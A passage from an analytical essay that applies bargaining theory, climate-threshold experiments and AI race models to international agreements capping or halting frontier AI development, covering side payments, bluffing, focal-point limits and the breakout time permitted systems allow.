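Changing B's opinion of lesser systems has a much smaller effect. If its estimate for the race returns to 15% and it is certain the higher cap is safe, instead of seeing a 1% risk, the cap wins narrowly, with a product of 25,000 against 24,800. B's beliefs about lesser systems can therefore decide a close case, but they don't give it a reason to leave the negotiation. Its leverage comes from being able to tolerate a failed negotiation.

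A can also get the limit it wants by being less afraid of a race. If B puts the risk of a race at 8% and A puts it at 20% instead of 40%, A's gains fall to 110 for the halt and 50 for the cap. The products of the two parties' gains are then 1,100 for the halt and 1,000 for the cap, so the solution returns to the halt, the stricter limit that A prefers.

This does not depend on Nash's particular rule. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces one of his assumptions and derives a solution that gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. If A and B can settle the matter by drawing lots, this solution gives the higher cap a 36% chance when B puts the risk of a race at 15%, and a 72% chance when B puts it at 8%.

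B's estimate may also fall after it signs. Finke expects governments to revise their views of AI's risks and benefits faster than they do in other areas of policy. If B agreed to a halt when its estimate was 15% and later lowered that estimate to 5%, it would want to leave, even if everyone had complied and the halt had worked as planned.

### If the higher cap leads to a race

So far B has assumed that a cap will hold. Suppose instead that the higher cap leads to a race with probability *q* and that a halt does not. What determines *q* is a separate question, which depends largely on how much the permitted systems help to build forbidden ones. With B's original estimate of 15% for a race, the cap is worth

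(1 − q) × 40 + q × (−50) = 40 − 90q

This is less than the halt's 30 once *q* exceeds 1/9. B therefore prefers a halt when the chance of escalation is above about 11%, even if it still believes the models allowed by the cap are almost perfectly safe.

If B puts the risk of a race at 8%, it prefers the halt only when *q* is above 1/2, because it minds a race much less. But the Nash solution returns to the halt at a lower *q*, about 21%, because escalation also reduces what A gains from the cap.

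C, by contrast, favours escalation because it likes the race best. The cap is worth 50 + 30q to C, which rises with the chance that the cap will fail, so C needs compensation of 30 × (1 − q) to accept it. C therefore needs the least compensation when it expects the agreement to collapse, and A should be wary if a sceptic suddenly becomes willing to accept a high cap.

### Why talks can fail when a deal exists

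Even when there are deals that every party would accept, the parties may not reach one. Fearon's two main reasons are that one side may hide what it knows and that the sides may be unable to trust each other to keep their word.

He illustrates the problem of trust with two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a fight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. A threat to retaliate doesn't help, because the victim won't be alive to carry it out.

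In the example with $100, suppose whoever attacks first wins 80% of the time. A surprise attack is then worth 0.8 × $100 − $20 = $60 to either state. No split of $100 can give both $60, so at least one will be tempted to break any deal. Yet both would be better off with an even split than with a war. A halt has the same weakness if a country could train a stronger model in secret and gain a lead that the others could never reverse. Faster detection helps by reducing the cheater's chance of winning.

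Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study this temptation with a model of two states that each choose to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe costs both states C. A state that races is faster, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. They use the model to find how large C must be before a state prefers to pause.

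Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and capability largely decides who wins. By the formulas in the paper's appendix, both states will race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each state will pause even if the other races. Between these two figures, each state's best choice is to do what it expects the other to do, so both will pause only if each trusts the other to pause.

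When one state is ahead, the two can have different incentives. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both pause, it will stop once C is above about 1.35, even if the other state doesn't. The trailing state continues until C reaches about 3.6, even if the leader has stopped, because racing gives it a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call the situation where C is between these values "Subversion".

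These thresholds help explain why the titles of two other papers seem to contradict each other. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. They reason that anyone who believes the winner would have a decisive military advantage should also expect the race to bring a serious risk of war or loss of control. States that put survival first should therefore prefer mutual restraint. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find that countries are more likely to race when the advantage of being first is larger than the perceived risks. When the risks seem larger, countries may still race, but cooperation is more stable. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the advantage of winning.

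The odds of successful cheating matter too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers agreements that rely on devices built into AI chips, and assumes a roughly 10% chance of catastrophe without coordination. On its assumptions, cheating looks rational only to a country that puts its odds of winning the race by cheating at 3 to 1 or better, as an overconfident government might.

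A party may also refuse a deal because the deal would make a rival stronger later. Fearon argues that a declining state may start a war even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept once its rival has grown. Under a high cap, a country behind the frontier could catch up and then demand better terms, so the leader might reject a cap that it would accept if the gap stayed the same. A halt would largely preserve the gap, but the country behind may object. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes calm its rival by giving up part of its new strength. In an AI agreement, the rising country could put its additional chips where the other side can inspect them.

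*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong post, applies Fearon's reasoning to AI and argues that there is a significant risk that rivals will attack each other before either has finished its system. If so, failed talks could lead to war as well as a race. That would make failure worse for every party and widen the range of deals they would all accept, provided they saw the danger in time.

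Fearon discusses a third explanation, that some stakes cannot be divided, but finds it less convincing. Before the Franco-Prussian War, France and Prussia disagreed over which prince should take the Spanish throne, and nobody proposed that the candidates take turns. In principle, though, states can nearly always divide a stake, draw lots for it or add a payment. Negotiators over superintelligence would be discussing a ceiling, a schedule and a list of exemptions, all of which they can adjust by small amounts, even though superintelligence itself may look indivisible because somebody either builds it or doesn't. When leaders fail to find such a compromise, Fearon suspects the cause is domestic politics more than the stake itself.

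### Bluffing about beliefs

Nash assumed that each party knows the other's preferences exactly, but in real talks B could misstate its beliefs. Suppose B puts the risk of a race at 15% but claims 8%. If A believes this, the solution moves from the halt to the higher cap, and B's true gain rises from 80 to 90. The bluff is worth trying if it adds less than a one-in-nine chance that the talks collapse. If B claims 5%, A may conclude that they can't agree on any limit and leave, and B would then face a race that it values at −50.

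A cannot find out what B would accept just by asking. Fearon shows that if a statement would win B a better deal, B has a reason to make it whether or not it is true, so A should learn nothing from it. In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" and took little notice.

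Statements are more informative when making them involves a sacrifice or risk, especially one that is greater for those who don't mean them. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops and making promises that voters would punish a leader for breaking. B could prove that it tolerates a race by building larger data centres and training larger models, but this would be dangerous if B were bluffing, and it would bring the race closer in either case. B could more safely prove that it fears a race by delaying a profitable model or inviting inspectors, which a party that saw little danger would be reluctant to do. But B has a reason to hide its fear, because if A knew about it, A would offer B a worse deal.

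The parties could instead share their evidence. Fearon adopts a standard argument that two fully rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, one of them knows something the other doesn't. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence, but Russia would not have believed Japan if it had simply announced its chances, and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it. An AI company with alarming results from an unreleased model could have a similar problem, because proving the results might require revealing its methods.

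However, much of the disagreement over AI has little to do with secrets. A and C could read the same test results and still disagree, because nobody has a reliable way to turn a test result into a probability of catastrophe. Fearon accepts that people can draw different conclusions about a complex problem from the same information, but he treats this as a limit on their rationality and leaves it out of his explanation. If A and C disagree mainly for this reason, sharing all their information would not settle the disagreement. They would have to bargain over a danger level that neither knows, a situation economists have studied in experiments.

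### Side payments and shared benefits

When B puts the risk of a race at 5%, a halt leaves B 20 worse off than a race would and A 310 better off. A could therefore pay B to accept the halt, and both would gain. Nash considered bargains in which the parties can pay each other in something they value equally, such as money. In his solution, they choose the option with the largest total gain and divide it evenly.

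| B's believed risk of a race | Limit without payments | Limit with payments | A pays B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Halt | Halt | 115 |
| 8% | Higher cap | Halt | 150 |
| 5% | None | Halt | 165 |

When payments are possible, B's tolerance of a race gets it more money instead of a higher cap. A should usually welcome this, since a higher cap exposes it to a danger that a payment does not. C would also agree to a halt, but only for a payment of at least 50.

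Scher and colleagues propose rewarding countries that join their agreement with security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Mueller lists technology-sharing agreements among the rewards that could make a country less inclined to attack its rivals. These offers work better with a halt than a shutdown, because a halt leaves valuable systems to share. A country that owns the best existing models could give others cheap access to them, or share medicines developed with their help. It should be more careful about handing over chips that the recipient could use in a later race.

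Sharing benefits also makes losing a race less frightening. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, if the loser can expect 30% of the value of a safe win, W falls from 1 to 0.7. Two equal states will then both pause if a catastrophe is at least about 0.8 times as bad as a safe win is good, down from 1.6 times without sharing. But a country that had won a race to superintelligence might see no need to keep its promise to share.

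While payments make an agreement more attractive, Scher and colleagues would use sanctions to make refusing worse for holdouts. In the worked example, C would accept the higher cap if sanctions lowered its payoff from racing by more than 30, and the halt if they lowered it by more than 50. Sanctions are less promising if C is the United States or China, because the others would need its help to enforce both the limit and the sanctions.

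Payments also have limits. Most of A's gain of 310 comes from avoiding a disaster, which doesn't give it money to pay with. A poor country might be terrified of a race but have very little to offer. Nash's simple rule for money also assumes that each additional unit matters about equally to both sides, which is unlikely for very large sums.

Payments also make bluffing more profitable. If B claims 5% instead of its true 15%, it receives 165 rather than 115 for the same halt. A country might start a frontier programme mainly to be paid to end it. A partial solution is to offer every member the same benefits, so that no country has a reason to exaggerate its willingness to race, and to pay them gradually, so that a country that cheats loses future payments.

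### Industries that gain from a high cap

Governments negotiate, but companies and voters influence what they want. Fearon leaves aside leaders who benefit from a war while others suffer the losses, though he considers such cases very important in practice. A high cap could create a similar imbalance, because companies that build models up to the cap would keep the profits while everyone shared the risk.

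A little political pressure is enough to change the result. Suppose B still puts the risk of a race at 15%, but its government adds 10 to the value it places on the higher cap because AI companies support the ruling party. B's gain from the cap rises from 90 to 100, the product rises to 25,000, and the cap narrowly beats the halt, though nobody's view of the danger has changed. Roussel and colleagues make a similar point about the United States, where a ruling party that wants to win the next election may neglect the country's long-term interests.

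AI companies would want different limits. The company with the best model might prefer a halt because it could give that company the monopoly that Eichengreen and colleagues warned about, while its competitors would want a cap high enough to let them catch up. Chipmakers would probably also prefer the high cap if companies needed more chips to reach it.

These interests would still matter after the parties signed. Finke expects companies to work hard to satisfy whatever condition would raise the limit, whether or not the risk had fallen. Others, such as a company the limit protected from competition, might try to keep it in place after AI had become safe.

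Governments could also give companies reasons to support an agreement. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and firms to enforce standards that make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Companies might join because governments would pay more for approved products, help with the cost of compliance and shut others out of valuable markets. The proposal would not cap capability, and market access is probably a weaker incentive for a company that must give up its next model. That incentive might still persuade a company that was already behind.

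### Should extinction be a number in a bargain?

Many people will object to weighing human extinction against economic growth on a single scale. Some will say that extinction is infinitely bad. Nash's method cannot accommodate this view, because it assumes that for any three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is as good as the middle one. If the worst outcome is infinitely bad, no gamble with any chance of it can be as good as a finite outcome.

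Parties that held this view would choose the option with the lowest risk of extinction and consider benefits only to break a tie. This makes agreement easier in the worked example, because C sees a 2% risk in the race and none in the limits, so it would now accept any of the limits. But the parties would still disagree about which limit to choose. A would insist on a shutdown because it sees a 2% risk in the halt, while B would prefer the halt and C the higher cap. The rule is also hard to follow in practice, since a government would have to give up any amount of prosperity for the slightest reduction in the risk.

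Scher and colleagues take a less extreme position. They consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and note that societies already take strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. This suggests setting a maximum acceptable risk instead of trading risk against benefits. Such a limit is probably closer to how people regulate nuclear power, but the parties would still disagree about the probabilities. If all three agreed never to accept a risk above 5%, A could accept only a shutdown or a halt, while C could still choose the race.

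A more practical objection is that the result depends on numbers nobody can measure. When B puts the risk of a race at 5%, it rejects the higher cap if the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000 but accepts it if the loss is above 1,250. C accepts the cap once the loss is above 2,500. Roussel and colleagues also find that the size of this loss, compared with the value of winning, is crucial. They argue that the perceived loss has been rising, based on expert statements, opinion polls and the founding of government AI safety institutes. This evidence suggests growing concern, but people may be more concerned because they think a catastrophe is more *likely*, and the model holds that likelihood fixed at 15%. The evidence also doesn't show that governments have become willing to give up a lead.

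The Nash solution may help predict what governments will agree to, but it is a poor guide to what is fair or to what governments owe the people they put at risk. Nash considered cases in which neither party could affect the other's welfare without its consent, but in an AI race B can endanger A simply by continuing. A's bargaining position is weak partly because of a danger that B would help create, and most of the people who would die in a catastrophe have no part in the negotiations.

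## Agreeing on a limit when nobody knows the danger level

Each party in the worked example had a definite estimate of the risk at each limit. Real negotiators would have to choose a limit without knowing where the danger begins, and each could hope that going slightly further would be safe. Climate negotiators face a similar problem, because greenhouse gases may push the climate past a tipping point, such as the loss of the polar ice sheets, but nobody knows at what concentration. Economists have studied how such uncertainty affects cooperation, first in theory and then in experiments where students played for money.

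### How a known threshold discourages free-riding

In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, the economist Scott Barrett (2013) models countries that each decide how much to cut their emissions. Each country pays the full cost of its own cuts, but all countries share the benefit. When warming is gradual, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does best by cutting little and leaving the work to others (*free-riding*), whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if they all made large cuts.

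A known threshold changes the incentives. Suppose that 20 countries must cut emissions by 600 units in total to prevent a disaster, and that 19 of them have each cut 30. If the last country cuts 29 instead of 30, it saves the cost of one unit but suffers the whole disaster. If the disaster is bad enough, the country will do its share without anyone forcing it. Barrett calls this a coordination problem. There is also a second stable outcome, in which countries don't cut enough, because a country that expects the others to fall short has no reason to pay for cuts that won't prevent the disaster. A treaty can help countries reach the better outcome by setting out what each can expect from the rest.

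Free-riding becomes attractive again if the threshold could lie anywhere within a range. Barrett cites an estimate, for example, that the polar ice sheets are at risk somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Countries acting together might do best to aim for the safe end of such a range. But a country that cuts its emissions by one unit less saves the full cost of that unit, and it shares the slightly higher risk of disaster with everyone else.

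Even a little uncertainty can have this effect. In one of Barrett's examples, 20 countries keep to their targets when the threshold is known to be 600 if the disaster would cost each of them at least 421. If the threshold could be anywhere from 590 to 610, the disaster would have to cost each country at least 8,703, about 20 times as much. The group's interest hardly changes, since preventing the disaster for certain is worth the joint cost once each country's loss reaches 50 in the first case and 55 in the second.

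Uncertainty about the size of the disaster does much less harm than uncertainty about the danger level. Countries can plan for the average loss they expect, and missing the target even slightly still causes the full loss. Before 2000, for example, nobody knew how much damage the millennium bug would do, but everyone knew the deadline for repairing their computers. The size of the disaster still matters, because self-interest keeps countries to a target only when the expected loss is large.

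### Testing the theory with students

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction on 500 students in Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on chips for a common pool. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each group member, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15.

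The students first proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, neither of which was binding. They then bought chips anonymously, and a computerised spinning wheel picked the threshold from a range they had known from the start. When the threshold was known to be 150, each student would finish with €12.50 if everyone bought 15 chips, and would lose €4 if nobody bought any.

When the threshold is uncertain, a selfish student has to decide whether one more expensive chip is worth buying. It costs €1 and returns €0.05, so the net cost is €0.95. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 145 and 155, the chip reduces the chance of losing €15 by ten percentage points, which is worth €1.50. If the range is 140 to 160, the reduction is only five points, worth €0.75, and the student does better to keep the money. Self-interest can therefore support the safe target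 only when

width of the range ≤ loss from the disaster ÷ net cost of one more unit of effort

With these payoffs, the dividing line is 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Ten groups played each version of the game.

| Threshold | Average chips per group | Students who gave at least what they pledged | Groups that avoided the disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 151 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| 145–155 | 154 | 80% | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had a chance of 30% to 80% |
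| 140–160 | 117 | 55% | None |
| 135–165 | 113 | 46% | None |
| 100–200 | 77 | 18% | None for certain; 1 had a 7% chance |

The average threshold was 150 in every version, yet contributions collapsed between the second row and the third, at the dividing line the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that the students would contribute nothing in the last three versions. They were less selfish than that, but they still didn't contribute enough to prevent the disaster.

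Pledges became less reliable as the range widened. The average pledge rose slightly, from 14.7 chips to 15.8, while the average contribution fell by about half, from 15.1 to 7.7. In a questionnaire, students who had faced little uncertainty said they pledged mainly to signal what they would do, while those who had faced more said they mainly hoped to make others contribute. A government or company that promises restraint while the danger level is vague may likewise be hoping mainly to make others hold back.

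The first and last rows come from Barrett and Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), which also tested uncertainty about the size of the loss and found no effect on cooperation.

Groups can fail even when they know the threshold. Barrett describes an earlier game by Milinski and colleagues in which each group of six students had to contribute €120 over ten rounds, with each student starting with €40. If a group fell short, each student had a 90% chance of losing whatever money they had left. Only five of the ten groups succeeded. Barrett thinks the main reason for the failures was almost surely that the students could not communicate, let alone negotiate a treaty.

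### How far this applies to AI

The experiments suggest that learning more about the danger level may not help negotiators until they have learned a lot. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 did not produce a single success, but narrowing it from 20 to 10 made a large difference. Barrett and Dannenberg also warn that early signs of a tipping point may be false or come too late. Capability tests on AI models can also give false signals or give them too late.

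AI could be an easier case than the climate because the possible loss is so large. Suppose that a party would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, that each new generation of models is worth 20 to whoever builds it, and that danger is equally likely to begin with any of the next ten generations. Building the next generation then carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, or an expected loss of 100. A party that believed these numbers would hold back if its rivals did.

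However, a party may have much more to gain from crossing the limit than the students did. A student who held back a chip saved less than €1. If the next generation of models gave a country a decisive lead over its rival, those models might be worth 200 to the country instead of 20, and it would build them despite the expected loss of 100.

Parties also disagree about whether a danger level exists. The students knew that there was a threshold and how likely each value was. In similar experiments, cooperation suffered especially badly when players did not know these odds. Suppose a sceptical party gives only a 10% chance that danger begins anywhere in the next ten generations. It expects to lose 10 and gain 20 by building the next one, so it goes ahead. Even after nine safe generations, it would put the risk of the tenth at about 1% and build that one too. A better estimate of *where* the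 danger level would be, if there is one, would do little to change this party's mind.

Another difference is that emission cuts add up, so one country can make up for another's shortfall. With AI, a single developer that crosses the danger level may harm everyone, however careful the others are. A party therefore has much less reason to hold back if it expects another to continue.

The small number of leading AI countries should help, although it does not move the dividing line in the game with chips, where each player compares the cost of a chip with a personal loss. Barrett finds that a treaty among three or fewer countries can hold even when fear of the threshold is not enough to keep them in it. If one left, the others would reduce their own efforts, which is a serious punishment in so small a group. This result depends on the costs and benefits he assumes, and it requires the threat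 to be credible. The United States might not want to answer Chinese cheating by starting a race it considers suicidal.

### What models of AI races add

Models of AI races usually leave out the search for a danger level and concentrate on how rivals respond to one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early example. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and then causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

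If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster with n teams is

1 − μ/(e × n)

or zero if this is negative. More teams and more enmity increase the risk. A higher μ reduces it, because skill then matters more and cutting corners matters less. The table uses the formulas in the paper with μ set to 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, full enmity | Five teams, full enmity | Two teams, half the enmity |
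|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% |

In one model of an AI race, information about rivals can make the race more dangerous, because a leader who sees that another team is close will give up safety to stay ahead. Letting foreign inspectors into AI companies might have the same drawback, since they could discover how small the leader's advantage is. But the teams in the model have no agreement to inspect, and they cannot stop racing and can only choose how careful to be. Armstrong and colleagues, who built the model, also assume that no disaster is worse than losing to the most hated rival, which makes recklessness more attractive than it would be to anyone who fears extinction more.

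More recent work is about whether the parties would stop if they could. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, summarises the popular argument for racing as "if we don't build it, then they will". On this view, that would be worse, so each side should race whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reply that speed increases the risks to the racing country too, that the benefits of winning may be smaller than people expect, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race.

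If they are right, the parties may instead face the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. Each side wants to stop if the other stops and to race if the other races, so there are two stable outcomes, as in Barrett's coordination problem. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that any change in incentives that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a "stag hunt" (another name for a trust dilemma). Negotiators in a trust dilemma can therefore succeed with weaker sanctions than a prisoner's dilemma would require, as long as each side can reassure the other.

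The prospect of a larger catastrophe does not always encourage restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players who are already racing and must decide when to deploy AGI. The winner takes nearly everything, but a failure ruins both. Each player would suffer the same catastrophe if its rival deployed first, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect when they deploy. Tan calls the cases in which players deploy despite expecting a net loss the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. He also expects smaller disasters to fail as warnings, because they leave the prize for winning intact.

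This seems to contradict Abraham and colleagues, who find that cooperation can be stable when the perceived risk is larger than the advantage of being first. Tan explains that they study players who can still choose whether to race, while his players take a rival's acceleration for granted. His cancellation depends on that assumption, because if holding back would lead the rival to hold back too, deploying adds a risk that the player could have avoided. His model is therefore a better argument for agreeing early than for considering agreement impossible. His remedies include sharing the winner's prize and making developers liable for the harm they cause. Root (2026) is more hopeful about the effect of danger, suggesting in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control to a race model could create conditions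 for cooperation.

Although uncertainty about the danger level makes an agreement harder, uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and who would do it first, can help. Roussel and colleagues include a measure of this second kind of uncertainty. If it doubles, two equal states would each pause regardless of the other once a catastrophe is 2.2 times as bad as a safe win is good, down from 8.9 times. The states are less tempted to cut corners because doing so is less likely to decide who wins.

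Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of the seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. The model assumes the risk of catastrophe is the same however far a state goes, so it can help explain why states might stop, but it can't be used to work out where they should stop.

### The case for a simple line

If the danger threshold is unknown, negotiators can create one of their own. Barrett jokes that a doomsday machine would solve the climate problem if it were certain to cause a catastrophe at a stated concentration of greenhouse gases. A more practical method is to attach a penalty to an agreed limit, as the Montreal Protocol did by restricting trade to protect the ozone layer. A country that exceeded a ceiling on training compute could then expect sanctions, even if it doubted the model was dangerous. The ceiling could differ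 from the danger level, but everyone would have to know when somebody had crossed it.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why some lines are easier to agree on than others. He asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. These answers worked only because each person could guess that the other would think of them too, and such an answer is now called a *focal point*. Schelling applied the idea to war, where enemies may keep to limits they have never negotiated. "No gas" is a clear limit, but "some gas" leaves both sides to guess how much, where and against whom.

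Barrett and Dannenberg's students were also willing to waste a few euros to have a target that was easy to understand and split equally. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, the cheapest way to be completely safe was to buy 155 chips, which ten people cannot divide evenly. Almost half the students proposed 160 instead, or 16 each, although the group could never need that many.

For AI, the clearest limits are no general models at all and no models stronger than the existing ones. A ceiling in FLOP is more arbitrary. If negotiators can agree on 10²⁵, a country that wants slightly more can ask why they should not agree on 2 × 10²⁵. A limit of zero avoids this problem, which is one attraction of the zero-yield rule in the nuclear test ban. A limit at existing models, however, moves with every release. GPT-4 was an obvious place to stop in March 2023 but would be an odd choice now.

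In his 2023 TIME essay, Yudkowsky suggested a narrow exemption for biology, under which developers would have had to stop before the system began to talk or plan. He said he would drop even this exemption if it complicated a shutdown.

Complications would make a limit harder to verify. Inspectors could check the training data, but they would find it much harder to tell when a system had started to plan. Other industries would ask for exemptions, and each new one would leave the other parties less sure whether a large training run was a violation.

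But a total ban may lose parties that would sign a partial one. In the worked example, once B puts the risk of a race at 8%, it refuses a shutdown but still accepts a halt. The exemption for biology is especially hard to give up because of its medical benefits. Someone who expects everyone to die otherwise loses little by dropping it, but a far-danger party would be giving up systems it considers safe and valuable.

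A limit can allow exceptions and still be simple. Inspectors could enforce "no training on anything except molecular and genetic data" without predicting what a model will be able to do. They would have to make that prediction to enforce an exemption for any system that "cannot plan". Negotiators could reasonably accept the first kind of exemption and refuse the second, especially if a country with many chips would not join without the first. A ban with no exceptions would be easier to understand, but if it kept that country out, the country could still build the system everyone else had given up.

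## How permitted systems can lead to escalation

Any limit that permits some AI also leaves people with resources they could use to break the limit. Exempting chatbots keeps data centres running, and setting a ceiling above today's models lets engineers continue working on stronger ones. Limits on uranium enrichment have the same weakness, since a country that makes reactor fuel is already part of the way to a bomb.

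In the worked example, the far-danger party preferred a halt to a higher cap once it saw more than a one-in-nine chance that the cap would lead to a race. That chance depends largely on breakout time, the time a party needs to go from permitted activity to a forbidden system. The other parties can notice and respond to a breakout that takes years, but if it takes only weeks, each has to worry about what the others might do next month.

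### What shortens and lengthens breakout time

The most direct route to escalation is through the chips that serve chatbots. Most of them can also train models, so a country with enough of them in well-connected data centres could start a forbidden training run without building anything. This latent training capacity grows with demand for chatbots, and a larger fleet of chips finishes a given run sooner.

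Breakout takes longer if the fleet is unsuitable for training, for example because it consists of inference-only chips. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares' 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let inspectors limit how fast chips calculate and exchange data. If inspectors still could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. Chips also wear out, and in a LessWrong post MIRI, the institute where Scher and colleagues work, expects the stock of any country cut off from new chips to shrink gradually. A halt loses this advantage if it lets companies keep replacing ordinary chips.

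Revenue from permitted systems can also lead to escalation, though more slowly. Subscriptions pay for chips, salaries and research, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that improvements in AI also attract more investment in AI companies and hardware. A higher cap would strengthen this effect, because each permitted model could help pay for the next. But if investors expected the limit to last, they would have little reason to fund research whose results nobody could sell. The danger is greater if they expect the limit to end soon. Finke notes that developers confident that an agreement will expire could spend its last years preparing for a larger effort.

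The number of skilled staff is easier to estimate than future investment. Scher and colleagues counted a total of 2,708 contributors named by the developers of six leading models. Some companies publish no such lists, so the researchers estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Only a few hundred of these may be essential. In 2025 the head of Amazon's AGI research lab estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge computing budget.

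A company that keeps selling a chatbot keeps some of these people together, and they stay in practice by correcting its faults. Dispersing them would lengthen breakout time at that company but might shorten it elsewhere. MIRI warns that even a few researchers who moved to a country outside the agreement could help that country's AI programme disproportionately. Governments had the same worry about Soviet nuclear scientists, and in 1994 they set up an international centre to keep those scientists in peaceful work. MIRI similarly proposes funding safer research jobs for former AI developers. A halt may reduce this risk more than a shutdown would, because it leaves more of these people with legal jobs in their field.

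Existing models can shorten the time to breakout by doing part of the AI research, as they already do at Anthropic. A ban on using them for this research would lengthen that time again, and so would a shortage of chips for running experiments to test the ideas they generate.

### How long a breakout would take

Data-centre construction times give a rough idea of how much time these leftovers save. According to Epoch AI figures cited by Finke, the fastest that anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is around four months. The fastest plan for one that draws a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, allows 12 months.

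Suppose a country wants to repeat a training run as large as Astra's, which Fithian estimates took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. Suppose also that its rivals take 90 days to notice, which is the interval between chip register updates in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

| What the country starts with | Construction | Training | Breakout time | Time left to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
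| Running data centres with chips that can train | None | 4–6 months | 4–6 months | 1–3 months |
| Chips, but no suitable site | 4 months | 4–6 months | 8–10 months | 5–7 months |
| Chips, but it needs a gigawatt site | 12 months | 4–6 months | 16–18 months | 13–15 months |
| No AI chips and no factories to make them | A decade or more | 4–6 months | A decade or more | Nearly all of it |

Keeping inference data centres therefore saves a country between four and 12 months of construction. If it had four times as many chips and could link them without loss, it would finish the run in a month to six weeks, before the next update of the register. If algorithms improved at the threefold yearly rate, after one year the original chips could train an equally capable model in six to nine weeks.

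These figures could be too low, since a system well beyond Astra would need more computation and perhaps new research. They are also based on the assumption that a construction site is no easier to notice than a training run. But satellites would probably reveal a gigawatt site well before it was finished, so a country that has to build one would give its rivals more warning than the table shows.

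### The commitment problem

A party with no plan to break out may still be unable to reassure others. B, the far-danger party in the worked example, is content with lesser systems today, but it might change its mind after reassuring test results or a change of government, and it can't prove in advance that it won't. If a breakout takes a year and a half, A can wait to respond until B's intentions change, but if it takes a few weeks, A has to respond to what B could do and may prefer to act early.

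Fearon's declining state, which fights because it fears the terms it will face later, has the same problem. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell found that such a fear makes peace impossible if the rising side's power grows so quickly that the increase in what it could take by force exceeds what a war would waste.

For example, suppose two states compete for something worth 10 a year for ten years, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war over whatever remains. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning a war today but only a 30% chance next year. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to it and 30 to its rival. Next year the rival could get 0.7 × 90 − 10 = 53 by fighting, so it will accept no less then, whatever it promises today. Even if the declining state receives everything this year, it can expect at most 47 from peace, which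 is less than the 50 it expects from war, so it fights now.

Both states would have been better off with a 60–40 split, but the rival cannot commit to one. The amount it can take by force rises by 23, from 30 to 53, while a war wastes only 20. If the rival's power grew more slowly, so that the declining state's chance of winning was 45% next year and 30% the year after, the declining state could get up to 54 from peace and would not attack.

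A breakout from an AI agreement would shift power greatly if it brought a decisive lead, and suddenly if breakout time were short. Permitted systems that shorten breakout time can therefore lead to conflict even when nobody cheats. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states may disagree about which of them is gaining. They think even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

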